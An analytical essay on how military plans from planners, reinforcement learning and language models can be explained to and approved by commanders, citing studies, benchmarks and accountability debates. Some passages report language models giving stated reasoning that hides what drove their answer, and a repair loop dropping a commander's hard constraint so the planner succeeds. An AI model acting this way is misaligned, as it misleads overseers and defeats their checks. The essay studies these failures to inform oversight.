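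Courts have disagreed too. A trial chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that the Old Bridge in Mostar was a military objective, but that destroying it was disproportionate because its destruction cut residents off from food and medicine. The appeals chamber overturned the conviction, citing military necessity.

Critics object that a commander usually cannot know whether a hospital has generator fuel or how many of its patients are in danger. Hathaway and colleagues reply that earlier wars provide evidence about such effects, and that staffs make many targeting decisions through a deliberate process that leaves time to investigate. This reply is convincing for the clinic's generator, which somebody can ask about before the strike, but less convincing for the combined effect of 40 strikes on a city's health service.

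Simulation might help. The legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon writes that the worst humanitarian consequences of recent attacks on infrastructure in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan came from prolonged disruption of connected systems, not from the first strike. Geairon suggests in *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) that AI tools could estimate how long a power cut would last and which hospitals and water supplies it would affect. But wartime data often omit improvised repairs and the informal routes that aid workers use, so a simulation might not count the harm if a strike blocked one of those routes.

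### Explanations of an earlier plan

At ten seconds per action, reading a 500-action plan takes 83 minutes. CADET could replace that plan in 20 seconds. Kott and colleagues imagined officers using CADET like a spreadsheet, changing part of the sketch and seeing the details update almost at once. An officer could therefore still be reading an explanation after the plan had changed several times.

One remedy is to show only what has changed. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) examines a similar approach for software that learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Its contrastive explanations describe a new policy only where it differs from one the user already knows. For a military plan, this would save a lot of reading, but an officer who missed the third of ten revisions would misunderstand the tenth.

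A list of changed actions can also miss a change in purpose. Suppose the commander has approved the strike because it lets the aircraft fly. The aircraft then breaks down, and a hurried officer replaces the flight with clearing the road and driving but leaves the strike in the plan. The list shows one action removed and two added, but not that the strike no longer helps anyone reach the port. The software should therefore compare causal links as well as actions and warn that the strike has lost its purpose.

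Baier and colleagues list changes of plan among the open questions for research on sequences. They also ask how a system can account for events its model did not capture, such as unmodelled side effects of its own actions.

### Grouping and summarising actions

Grouping actions into larger tasks makes a plan much shorter. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) describes three basic ways of simplifying a planning model, and each can hide something that matters to the clinic:

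| Simplification | In the evacuation | What the reader no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Merge alternative actions | "strike radar" and "jam radar" become "suppress radar" | only the strike cuts the clinic's power |
| Merge a sequence | "clear road" and "drive" become "evacuate by road" | the civilians wait five hours before leaving |
| Drop a detail | "strike with a large bomb" becomes "strike" | how far the blast will reach |

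Experts can write such simplifications by hand, but this is slow and expensive, so the paper explores whether language models can do it.

Ignoring the wrong details can produce plans that do not work, so *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination* proposes giving each larger task a summary of everything that any version of it might need or change. "Suppress radar" would then carry the note "clinic may lose power", which a senior officer could see without opening the task. de Silva, Sardina and Padgham (2017), in *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*, present algorithms that derive the preconditions and effects of larger tasks automatically.

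The summaries leave out which version of a task produces an effect, and when, as *Abstract Reasoning for Planning* acknowledges in its introduction. The officer learns that the clinic may lose power, but not that jamming the radar would avoid this. At the top of a large plan, the officer might read that the operation may affect almost every building in town, which would be true but nearly useless. Software could reduce this problem by separating effects that every version of a task has from those that depend on a later choice.

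Summaries that compare options can leave out what the options have in common. *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (2022) presents a method for describing several patterns of behaviour compactly while keeping them easy to tell apart. This would suit a commander comparing three courses of action. But if all three cut off power to the clinic, a summary of their differences may omit the power loss.

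### Choosing a plan that is easier to explain

The planner itself can look for a plan with a short explanation. *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) does this for vehicles that must not collide. The method divides the journey into periods in which no two paths cross, and draws one picture for each period. A supervisor can then quickly see that the vehicles stay apart, as long as there are not too many pictures.

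Dividing a finished plan into the fewest possible pictures is quick. But finding a plan that needs no more than a given number of pictures is NP-complete even for two vehicles, so the computing time may grow exponentially with the size of the map. This difficulty does not arise when the two vehicles' routes only have to avoid collisions. One version of Kottinger and colleagues' software took about as long as an ordinary route planner and produced plans that needed far fewer pictures, but it is not guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists.

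Reducing the number of pictures often makes the routes longer. In an evacuation, that could mean more hours on a dangerous road, so the commander should know how much travel time the simpler explanation adds. The pictures also show only whether convoys collide. They would not show, for example, that a convoy blocks the road to the hospital.

### Detail on demand

An interface can also show a few large tasks and let the operator open the ones that look important. With eight items on each screen, three levels can hold 512 actions, and an operator can reach any of them in three steps. Reading everything would mean going through $8 + 64 + 512 = 584$ items, more than the 512 in a plain list, so the interface saves time only because operators leave most tasks unopened.

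CADET's users could step through the plan as it expanded, about ten tasks at a time, and intervene along the way. They typically did this only a few times, until they knew the tool and felt confident in its conclusions, and then let it expand the whole plan at once. Their confidence may have been justified, but they had stopped using the feature that would have let them check.

A label such as "suppress air defences" does not show that the action could harm a clinic, so harmful side effects should appear on the top screen. The list might be long for a large operation, but shortening it means deciding that some harms do not need a commander's attention. A person with the authority to make that decision should make it.

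### Contrast

An answer to "why this rather than that?" is usually shorter than a full explanation of an action, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) measures how much shorter. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using beliefs, desires and intentions. Winikoff's agents arrange their goals in a tree, much as a hierarchical planner arranges its tasks.

In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is not in her office. Two factors are enough to explain why the agent took its own card rather than someone else's: its own card was available, and the agent preferred to use it.

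Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared full explanations with contrastive ones. Once the full explanations had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same as the full ones grew. This is encouraging for large plans, although some contrastive explanations could still be long even if the median stays flat. Winikoff based the dimensions of the trees on an existing example with 22 nodes, so the result may not hold for a plan with 500 actions and shared equipment.

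In the human study, participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions. Winikoff excluded inattentive and inconsistent respondents and analysed the answers of the remaining 104.

| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
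|---|---|
| Preference | contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no significant difference in two |
| Trust | higher for both systems (medians of 3.5 against 3.0, and 3.67 against 3.17, out of 5) |
| Self-assessed understanding | higher in one scenario out of six |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | higher in two scenarios out of six |
| Perceived quality, level of detail | no significant difference |

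The result for understanding is weak. With six independent comparisons, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one would reach $p < 0.05$ by luck, and this one had $p = 0.041$. It also reflects how well people thought they understood the system, which may differ from how well they actually understood it.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than giving none. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complicated.

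The scenarios also show that a contrastive explanation can omit a reason for an action. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. This explains why the robot did not toss the pancake, but omits that the first side was ready. In another scenario, a drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. The contrastive explanation was that the drone was flying to the station instead of charging because it had not arrived yet, which omits the low battery. Participants preferred the full explanation in both cases.

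Winikoff warns that a contrastive explanation has to address the alternative the user has in mind, and recommends letting users state it. Winikoff also warns that poor or overlong explanations can reduce trust, and that developers should test them on representative users. But for a military plan, lower trust may be the right response. An operator who learns from a full explanation that the strike will cut off the clinic should trust the plan less than one who learns only that flying is faster than driving.

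## Plans produced by language models and other learned systems

The explanation of a classical plan comes from a written planning model, so a reviewer can look up any line of it, even when the whole explanation is too long to read. A language model can produce a plan without a written planning model. It is trained to predict text, and it writes a plan as it writes everything else, one short piece at a time. Given the evacuation order, it might write "strike the radar, then fly the civilians to the port" and add a tidy list of preconditions and priorities.

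A language model can list preconditions and priorities as a planner does, but its list tells the operator less. A planner cannot include a strike unless "target authorised" holds in its planning model. When a language model writes "precondition: target authorised", it produces a phrase that often appears in such plans, and it might have proposed the same strike even if the order had never mentioned authorisation. Similarly, when it writes "crew safety took priority", there is no corresponding weight that the operator could find and change. If the operator asks "why not drive?", the language model generates more text, and it may give a different reason if asked again.

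The stated reasons can still be useful. In the example, the aircraft cannot fly while the radar is on, and an officer who has to judge only this plan can test that reason without knowing how the system produced the plan. Software often works out a classical plan's causal links afterwards too, but anyone can check those links against the planning model. Treating the stated reasons as a record of how the plan came about is riskier. An officer who reads that the system "considered the clinic" may assume that more patients there would have changed the plan, which may be false.

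### Whether stated reasons match what drives the answer

Researchers call a language model's written reasoning its chain of thought. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

A common test adds a hint to the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that, in studies by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), language models frequently gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Something similar could happen on a military staff. If the order included a remark that the general likes the air option, the language model might recommend the strike for that reason but justify it by the deadline. That argument would be sound but have little to do with the choice.

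Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. Applied to the evacuation, they would be:

- ask for a plan without any reasoning
- insert a mistake into the reasoning, such as "the road takes twelve hours"
- reword the reasoning without changing its meaning
- replace the reasoning with meaningless filler

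If a language model produces the same plan when its reasoning is removed or replaced with filler, it probably did not need the reasoning. If the reasoning matters, adding a mistake to it, such as a false claim about a road, should change the plan, but rewording it should not. Summaries of these experiments disagree about model size. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger language models were generally more faithful, whereas *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that doubts about faithfulness applied especially to larger ones.

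Other evidence is more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the language model needs it to reach the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were substantially more faithful than ordinary language models, though it used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. A plan with several deadlines and one bulldozer is hard to produce without working through it, so the reasoning given for such plans may also tend to be faithful.

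Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that language models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* also describes work showing that reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. Such omissions may be the more serious problem for ethical scrutiny, since every statement in an explanation of the strike could be accurate even if the explanation left out the clinic.

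An operator can test a language model's stated reason without access to the model's internals. *Position* (2026) sets out the method in a case study. The operator finds the factor that the model gave as decisive, changes it in the prompt, and checks whether the answer changes as the stated reason implies. Suppose the model wrote that it chose to strike the radar because the road takes too long. The operator changes the travel time by road from seven hours to two and asks again. If the model still chooses the strike, the stated reason was not decisive. The operator should repeat both versions several times, because the same prompt can produce different plans. The test is better at refuting a reason than at confirming one. If the plan changes, the travel time mattered, but the general's preference may have mattered too.

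### Plans from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software acts in a simulator many thousands of times, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns a policy for choosing its actions. A 2020 RAND Corporation study explored this approach to air mission planning by training software on simulated attacks against air defences. Bagci and colleagues' air-strike programs were also learned policies.

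*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) explains that many reinforcement learning systems estimate a value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. If striking the radar has a value of 0.8 and clearing the road 0.7, the software selects the strike. These values show which action ranked higher, but they contain no fact, such as "radar off", that could link the strike to the flight.

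One remedy is to learn a policy that people can read, such as a set of rules. Another is to train a simpler program to imitate the opaque one and then explain the simpler program. If the two choose the same action in 95% of situations, the explanations are wrong about at least some of the other 5%, which may well be unusual cases such as a clinic that shares a substation with a radar.

Three of the more than 250 papers that Saulières reviews combine learning with classical planning. A planner arranges the large steps, and a learned policy carries out each one. Software could then trace a causal link from a strike back to the flight before it, but how the aircraft flew its route would remain hard to explain.

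### Military systems since 2024

COA-GPT was an early attempt to have a language model write whole courses of action. Its developers put excerpts from military doctrine into the prompt, together with text and images about the mission. The model produced its first candidates within seconds and revised them in response to the commander's comments. *COA-GPT* describes tests against a human expert and reinforcement-learning programs in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II, but the system's scoring left out civilians.

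The Army tried out a later version with soldiers at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) still describes it as experimental. Its program manager, Amar Marathe, says that communicating intent to machines is a major difficulty, and leaders can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map. Researchers can also swap AI components without rebuilding the system, but evidence that one language model gives faithful reasons would not show that its replacement does.

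Thunderforge is aimed at higher headquarters. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach arm to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead the prototype, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). Defense One (2025) reported that the system would combine language models, simulations and wargames between software agents for the U.S. commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop (2025) noted that its first uses were to include developing campaigns and allocating resources across a theatre.

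Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a page promoting the company's e-book, advertises a 36% cut in planning time. *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a Breaking Defense item about the same e-book, attributes the result to independent testing by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". It reports that the teams using AI did work at least as good as the control groups'. The teams were timed on mission analysis, which is only one stage of planning. Neither account gives the number of teams or explains how quality was judged, so the figure is weak evidence for now.

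According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting, on 25 June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders clearly presented options within seconds. The software does not select or strike targets on its own. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply much of the technology.

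In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official from outside the programme considers tracking every agent's performance a major challenge. Illia Pashkov, the founder of a company in the field, fears a confident agent running "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

A log of the documents an agent opened, the databases it searched and the programs it ran would also help operators check its explanations. If an agent justifies a strike by the absence of civilians but the log shows that it never opened a file on the area's population, the operator has good grounds to reject the justification. The log doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did, but it can't show how the agent interpreted the documents it opened.

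The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) had officers try a language model that it had adapted for planning under time pressure. Its two studies had 71 participants in all, on courses in Halmstad and Skövde. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the tool was good at searching and summarising long orders and regulations, and several officers found it useful for trying out ideas. It was poor with maps, a serious weakness in land warfare. Many officers also thought that checking its answers took too long. An officer using a planner can look up whether a precondition holds in the planning model, but when a language model writes that a regulation permits a strike, the officer has to go back and read the regulation.

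### An infrared weapon under cloud

The Air Force's DASH experiments, held in Las Vegas with the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, include a case of software ignoring a physical condition. In DASH 2, in summer 2025, the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. But Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that not all the AI's options were viable (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). As an example, he described the software pairing a weapon that has an infrared sensor with a target under cloud.

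In planning terms, the weapon lacked a precondition such as "sky clear over the target". A planning model can lack it just as easily, but a weapons officer who reads the action description may notice the gap and can add the precondition in one line. A language model has no such line to inspect, though the accounts of DASH 2 do not establish whether the tools were language models. Claude attributed the faults partly to the short preparation time and expected developers to fix them.

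The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* adds that, in one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A single fault had therefore made about a fifth of the recommendations invalid, so an operator could not have found a sound alternative simply by asking for more options.

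The best tool's 97% success rate in DASH 3 is weak evidence of how well it handles clouds, because the simulation did not fully include the weather. Henley reports that staff introduced weather effects such as airfield closures by hand. Richards and Arrington (2026) add in *The Machine Staff* that the 97% came from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the data and translated the narrative material before the software received the problem. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the experiments, said that nobody had observed hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. This is reassuring about invented facts, but a plan without them can still leave out the weather.

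### MA-Bench

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what language models leave out. Three of its four authors work at Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor, but they have released the documents, prompts and graded answers, so others can check the results.

MA-Bench covers only mission analysis. Each of its ten fictional scenarios comes with ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes, some of them incomplete or contradictory. The language model has to write a brief of at most 3,000 words that covers, among other things, tasks, constraints, assumptions, risks and the decisions the commander will face.

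Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten scenarios. Some cover facts stated in a single document, while others call for a judgement that no document contains. In a scenario about protecting Cuban civilians, for example, the brief should identify the tension between that mission and a standing order to prepare plans for regime change. The requirements also include negative items for specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

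Each requirement has a weight $w$ of 9, 5 or 2, depending on its importance, and each mistake costs 5 or 9. If $P$ is the set of requirements and $N$ the set of possible mistakes, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} w_i\,[i \text{ met}] \;-\; \sum_{j \in N} |w_j|\,[j \text{ made}]}{\sum_{i \in P} w_i}$$

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. A similar test for the evacuation might award 9 points for noticing that the strike cuts the clinic's power, 5 for noticing that the road plan fits the deadline and 2 for a detail about the port, and deduct 9 for treating an unconfirmed radar location as certain. A brief that gets the first two right and avoids the mistake scores $14/16 = 0.875$. One that gets all three right but makes the mistake scores $7/16 \approx 0.44$.

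| Language model | Score | Items right | Mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.574 | 62% | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.540 | 58% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.514 | 56% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.505 | 56% | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.485 | 53% | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.481 | 53% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.460 | 51% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.452 | 51% | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.434 | 49% | 3.9 |
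| MiniMax M3 | 0.430 | 49% | 3.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.428 | 49% | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.410 | 47% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.393 | 45% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.371 | 44% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.370 | 44% | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.359 | 43% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.340 | 41% | 5.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.338 | 41% | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.307 | 38% | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.302 | 38% | 4.5 |

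With only ten scenarios, the scores are uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the order of neighbouring models in the table means little. Claude Fable 5.1's score is low partly because a content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs. It scores 0.510 when those briefs are excluded. Removing the word limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.078.

The language models met 58% of the requirements that could be met from a single document, but only 33% of those that needed judgement. They did well on constraints (72%) and badly on the information a commander would need before deciding (31%). About 60% of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements.

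This pattern weakens any scrutiny that relies on asking questions, because an operator can ask why a statement is in the brief but will rarely ask about something the brief never mentions. Checking the references doesn't help much either. In the Cuban scenario, one table names seven partner governments. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited that passage three times, each time correctly, but referred only to "willing regional partners", so a staff officer would not have known from the brief which governments to call.

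A language model, GPT-5.6, assigned the scores. It agreed with the majority of four experienced planners on 78% of the verdicts that had a majority, which is respectable given that the planners often disagreed with each other. Agreement fell to 64% on the most serious mistakes, so the last column of the table is less reliable than the others. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, because one brief takes a planning team a week or more, so it is unknown whether people would do better than 62%.

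### Having the language model write the planning model

The main remedy is to use the language model for what it does well, turning prose into a structured description, and to leave the search to a planner. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) presents a version that starts from text alone:

1. The language model extracts the relevant knowledge from the text.
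2. It writes the facts and actions in PDDL, with preconditions and effects.
3. Software checks each action for errors and inconsistencies, and the language model corrects what the check finds.
4. Software combines the actions into a complete domain description, and a planner searches for a plan.
5. If the planner fails, several AI agents evaluate and debate the reason, and the language model revises the description. The loop runs for a limited number of rounds.

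Once the planner succeeds, all the earlier methods of explanation become available, from tracing causal links to forcing a foil into the plan.

Another option is to run the language model's own plan through a plan checker. The checker starts from the initial facts, tests the first action's preconditions, applies its effects and moves on to the next action. If the plan began with the flight, the checker would stop there because the radar is still on. Checking a plan takes much less computation than searching for one, but somebody still has to supply the planning model.

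The approach now works fairly well on test problems. *PDDLCoder* (2026), which also revises its PDDL repeatedly, produced workable plans for 89.6% of 106 problems. Language models that wrote plans directly succeeded on up to 74.5%, and earlier methods of generating PDDL on only 45.3%. Using a planner therefore does not improve results if the description it receives is poor.

### What a valid plan leaves open

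If the planner and checker work correctly, every precondition in the plan holds when the planning model requires it, and the goal holds at the end. The planner also derives the plan from the written planning model, so an explanation based on that model is faithful, whereas a chain of thought may not be. These guarantees do not extend beyond the planning model. It is as hard to establish why the language model listed one effect and left out another as it would be to establish why it chose one plan over another if it had written the plan itself.

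A planner reveals some errors in a generated planning model much more reliably than others:

| Error in the generated model | Does the planner reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An action uses a fact that the model never declares | yes |
| The initial facts omit that the force has located the radar | only if there is no road plan to fall back on |
| The strike's effects omit the clinic | no |
| The goal covers only half of the civilians | no |
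| The deadline is missing | no |

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Silveira and Martins, 2026) studied such errors in generated problem descriptions, which contain the initial facts and the goal. It found that a description can be readable and solvable and still misstate the initial state, the goal or the quantity to optimise. A higher success rate with the planner did not necessarily mean a more accurate description. This makes PDDLCoder's 89.6% harder to interpret, because it counts plans that could be carried out, and the plan for half of the civilians could also be carried out.

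Language models may also write a goal when they should report that the aim cannot be expressed or achieved. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) describes cases in which they produced PDDL for such aims, although the prompt warned that some aims might be impossible to express or achieve in the domain. If the commander asked to "keep the town's trust" and the planning model had no fact for trust, the language model might substitute "no buildings destroyed". The planner would then satisfy that goal, and the explanation would present it as the commander's.

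Repairs can also remove content. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), one agent takes over when the planner keeps crashing. Its instructions forbid timed actions, numerical quantities and conditional effects, because the chosen planner does not support them. They also require it to encode all constraints explicitly, but the evacuation's eight-hour limit cannot be encoded directly without time or numbers. The planner might then return the road plan even if the real limit were six hours. A rule that the clinic loses power only when its generator is empty would also have to be removed or split into separate actions.

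A more worrying case is when the planner correctly finds no plan, as it would with a six-hour limit and a hard constraint that the clinic must keep its power. The commander needs to know that no plan exists. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* treats a search that ends without a solution as an error to be fixed. A language model tasked with making the planner succeed could drop the clinic's constraint, and the next round would produce a valid plan with a correct explanation. To prevent this, the commander could approve the goals and hard constraints before the loop starts, and the software could block changes to them. If no plan exists, the software should then report this to the commander, along with the conditions that conflict.

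Giving the language model less to write also helps. *SPAR* (2025) describes an earlier method, LLM+P, in which the action descriptions already exist and the language model adds only the initial facts and the goal. A military staff could have weapons specialists and lawyers review a library of actions in advance, so that an officer would only have to check the new part, which in the evacuation is six facts and a goal. But a library entry for striking a radar would not include this particular clinic, because the connection between radars and clinics differs from town to town. Somebody would therefore have to review the strike's effects again for every target.

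## Does responsible approval of a plan require an explanation?

Whether a planner or a language model proposed the radar strike, somebody has to approve it. Many people think that nobody should do so without an explanation. For plans based on a planning model, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever approves a plan answers for what it does.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they had the means to understand.
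3. Preconditions, postconditions and priorities give them that understanding.
4. Operators have the time and the disposition to use it.

If all four claims hold, such explanations should be a condition of approval. Philosophers and defence researchers disagree about the first two, which concern responsibility. Experiments can test much of the other two.

### Who answers for the plan

Armed forces expect commanders to answer for the plans they approve, but AI can make it unclear who approved what. In their study of Allied IMPACT, the system that let one operator manage 17 vehicles, Gaetjens and colleagues urged the Australian defence department to decide when operators and commanders are accountable for decisions that involve AI. The questions they want it to settle include:

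- Which decisions may software make on its own, and who is accountable for them?
- How much must the person authorising an action know about how the software arrived at it and how it will carry it out?
- How far must people be able to question the software?
- Should engineers and designers share the responsibility?
- Does a person's accountability match their rank?

An operator who receives a plan from a human staff can rely on a chain of people having assessed it, even without seeing their work. A plan generated by software may reach the operator without that assessment. If one operator also does the work of dozens, a fairly junior person may end up approving what several officers used to examine.

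An explanation of a plan cannot inform an approval given before the plan existed. Allied IMPACT, for example, carried out certain functions on its own because command had approved them in advance, as part of the system's design.

"Answering for" a plan can also mean several things. In a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Schraagen, 2024), Kate Devitt, who worked on the Australian study, cites a declaration on responsible AI that separates causing an outcome from being morally accountable for it, being legally liable for it, and having had the job of preventing it. Suppose the strike cuts power to the clinic because a modeller forgot that it shares a substation with the radar. The modeller helped cause the harm, an officer may have had the job of checking the model, and the commander who approved the strike may be legally liable. The approver therefore answers for the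 plan, but others may have to answer for it too.

### Blaming people for what they could not control

Devitt worries that an armed force may put operators in positions where layers of software nudge or coerce them into agreeing with a recommendation. After a disaster, the public will want somebody to punish, and the operator is the easiest person to find. Devitt calls such operators "cooked apples" rather than "bad apples". She thinks they risk disengaging from their work or suffering moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

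In another chapter of the same book, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson describes an extreme case. Phalanx is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and a human operator can approve each engagement. Simpson imagines a future version that has to destroy 1,000 drones in five seconds, but fires only while the operator holds down a button. This gives her five milliseconds per target. She is officially in control, but Simpson doubts that she is responsible for any mistake. He adds that an armed force might find the arrangement convenient because it could blame her instead of itself, and he considers this exploitative.

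Less dramatic limits on what a system offers or shows an operator raise the same problem. Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether an operator is accountable for a poor outcome if they had thought of a better option that the system did not offer. They also consider software that shows less information to an operator under stress. This might help the operator concentrate, but the omitted information might later prove vital.

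These cases support the claim that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they had the means to understand. They also show that understanding is not enough, because an operator who understands the radar strike perfectly still has little control over what happens if the screen offers no other option and no way to refuse.

In another respect, the claim asks too much. A commander may send tanks over a bridge because an engineer says it will hold, even if the commander cannot follow the engineer's calculations. We would still expect the commander to answer for the crossing. Ignorance can also be the fault. Devitt follows a tradition in which people are blameworthy for unintended harm if they were reckless (they could foresee it and did nothing) or negligent (they never considered it although it was probable). An officer who could have asked what else the strike would do, but did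 not, may be negligent because they did not know about the clinic.

A more defensible version of the requirement is that approvers need either enough understanding of the plan to notice a reason to refuse it, or good grounds for relying on someone or something else. An explanation is one way to meet this requirement, so its defenders have to show that it is better than the alternatives, or at least that it is still needed alongside them.

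Explanations can even make the distribution of blame less fair. Suppose the software lists 60 postconditions, the clinic is number 37, and the operator has two minutes to read the list, or two seconds per item. If the operator misses the clinic, the supplier will have a strong defence, because the log will show that the software displayed it. A rule that requires an explanation but not enough time to read it mostly protects the people who built the system.

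### Wood and the dog handler

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the U.S. Defense Department have both named explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that they expect too much of it, because explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or investigate its mistakes and do much less for the people who use it in combat.

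Wood begins with systems that don't need the research. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for instance, homes in on radio emissions. A soldier needs to know when it will and won't work, and training can teach that without making the soldier an engineer. He therefore thinks that predictability matters more than explanation. If an opaque weapon operates without human oversight, an explanation during the mission is useless because nobody is there to read it, and an explanation beforehand would have to cover every situation the weapon might encounter.

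When people do oversee the system, explanations can mislead them. Wood cites an image classifier whose heatmaps showed which parts of a dog photograph it had relied on for each label. The heatmap for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". A short explanation may leave out the faulty factor, while a long one takes more time than combat allows. Wood also fears that commanders will treat explainable systems as interchangeable, assuming that anyone with general training can run any of them, and that explainability will become a "check box" for permission to use a system.

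Wood's alternative is to train each system together with a human handler, as armies do with dogs. A good handler can't read the dog's mind but knows when it will behave. An animal psychologist might explain dogs' behavior better and still predict the handler's dog less well than the handler does. Wood's dog, Buddy, sniffs in at least six ways. Wood knows which of them means that Buddy has found food and needs to go on the leash, but a written description of the six would not help a stranger much.

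Wood also discusses the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. All 290 people on board died. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and failures of cooperation between units, and thinks explainable software would not have addressed these problems.

I doubt that much of this applies to plans, because Wood mostly discusses weapons in action.

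A staff choosing how to evacuate a town may have hours to decide, and there is somebody to read the explanation. The heatmap problem is also less serious for a planner, because an explanation that follows causal links comes from the same planning model as the plan.

Familiarity also teaches a handler something different from what an approver needs to know, because a dog does roughly the same job in every town, while the harm a plan causes depends on where it is carried out. An officer who has worked with a planner for years may know that it underestimates driving times, but won't learn from that experience that a particular radar shares a substation with a clinic.

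Wood's worry about the check box is harder to answer, because it applies to any rule that makes explanations a condition of approval. Officers who have to confirm that they received an explanation will do so whether or not they read it. Wood also accepts that explanations might improve a good human-machine team, so the disagreement is mostly about whether an armed force should put its effort into explanations or into building that team.

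### Move 37

Simpson raises another difficulty, which is that a good plan may have no reason that people can grasp. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. A human player would almost certainly not have made its 37th move in one game, and expert observers did not see at the time that the move would prove decisive. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and finds it elsewhere too, for example in simulated dogfights that an AI pilot won 5–0. The AI favoured head-on gun attacks, which are so dangerous that human pilots may not practise them.

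In Simpson's military example, software recommends sending a tank into a town where the standard tactic is to send infantry on foot. Tanks are vulnerable in streets, so the commander has good reason to object. But the software may have calculated that enemy infantry are very unlikely to be there, and that a fast, heavily armed vehicle can drive the enemy from positions near a vital bridge. If the commander cannot see those calculations, she has to choose between relying on her own judgement and relying on the software's general record.

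Simpson thinks a commander should follow the software if her armed force knows that it achieves objectives better and with less risk to the force's personnel and to civilians. He compares her with a patient who refuses a treatment because nobody can explain it. The patient is entitled to refuse because the patient bears the risk, whereas a commander who rejects a better plan for the same reason makes other people bear it. On this view, an explanation is a "softer" value that she may not sacrifice lives for. Responsibility and any praise for a victory then move from the commander to the institutions that tested and authorised the software.

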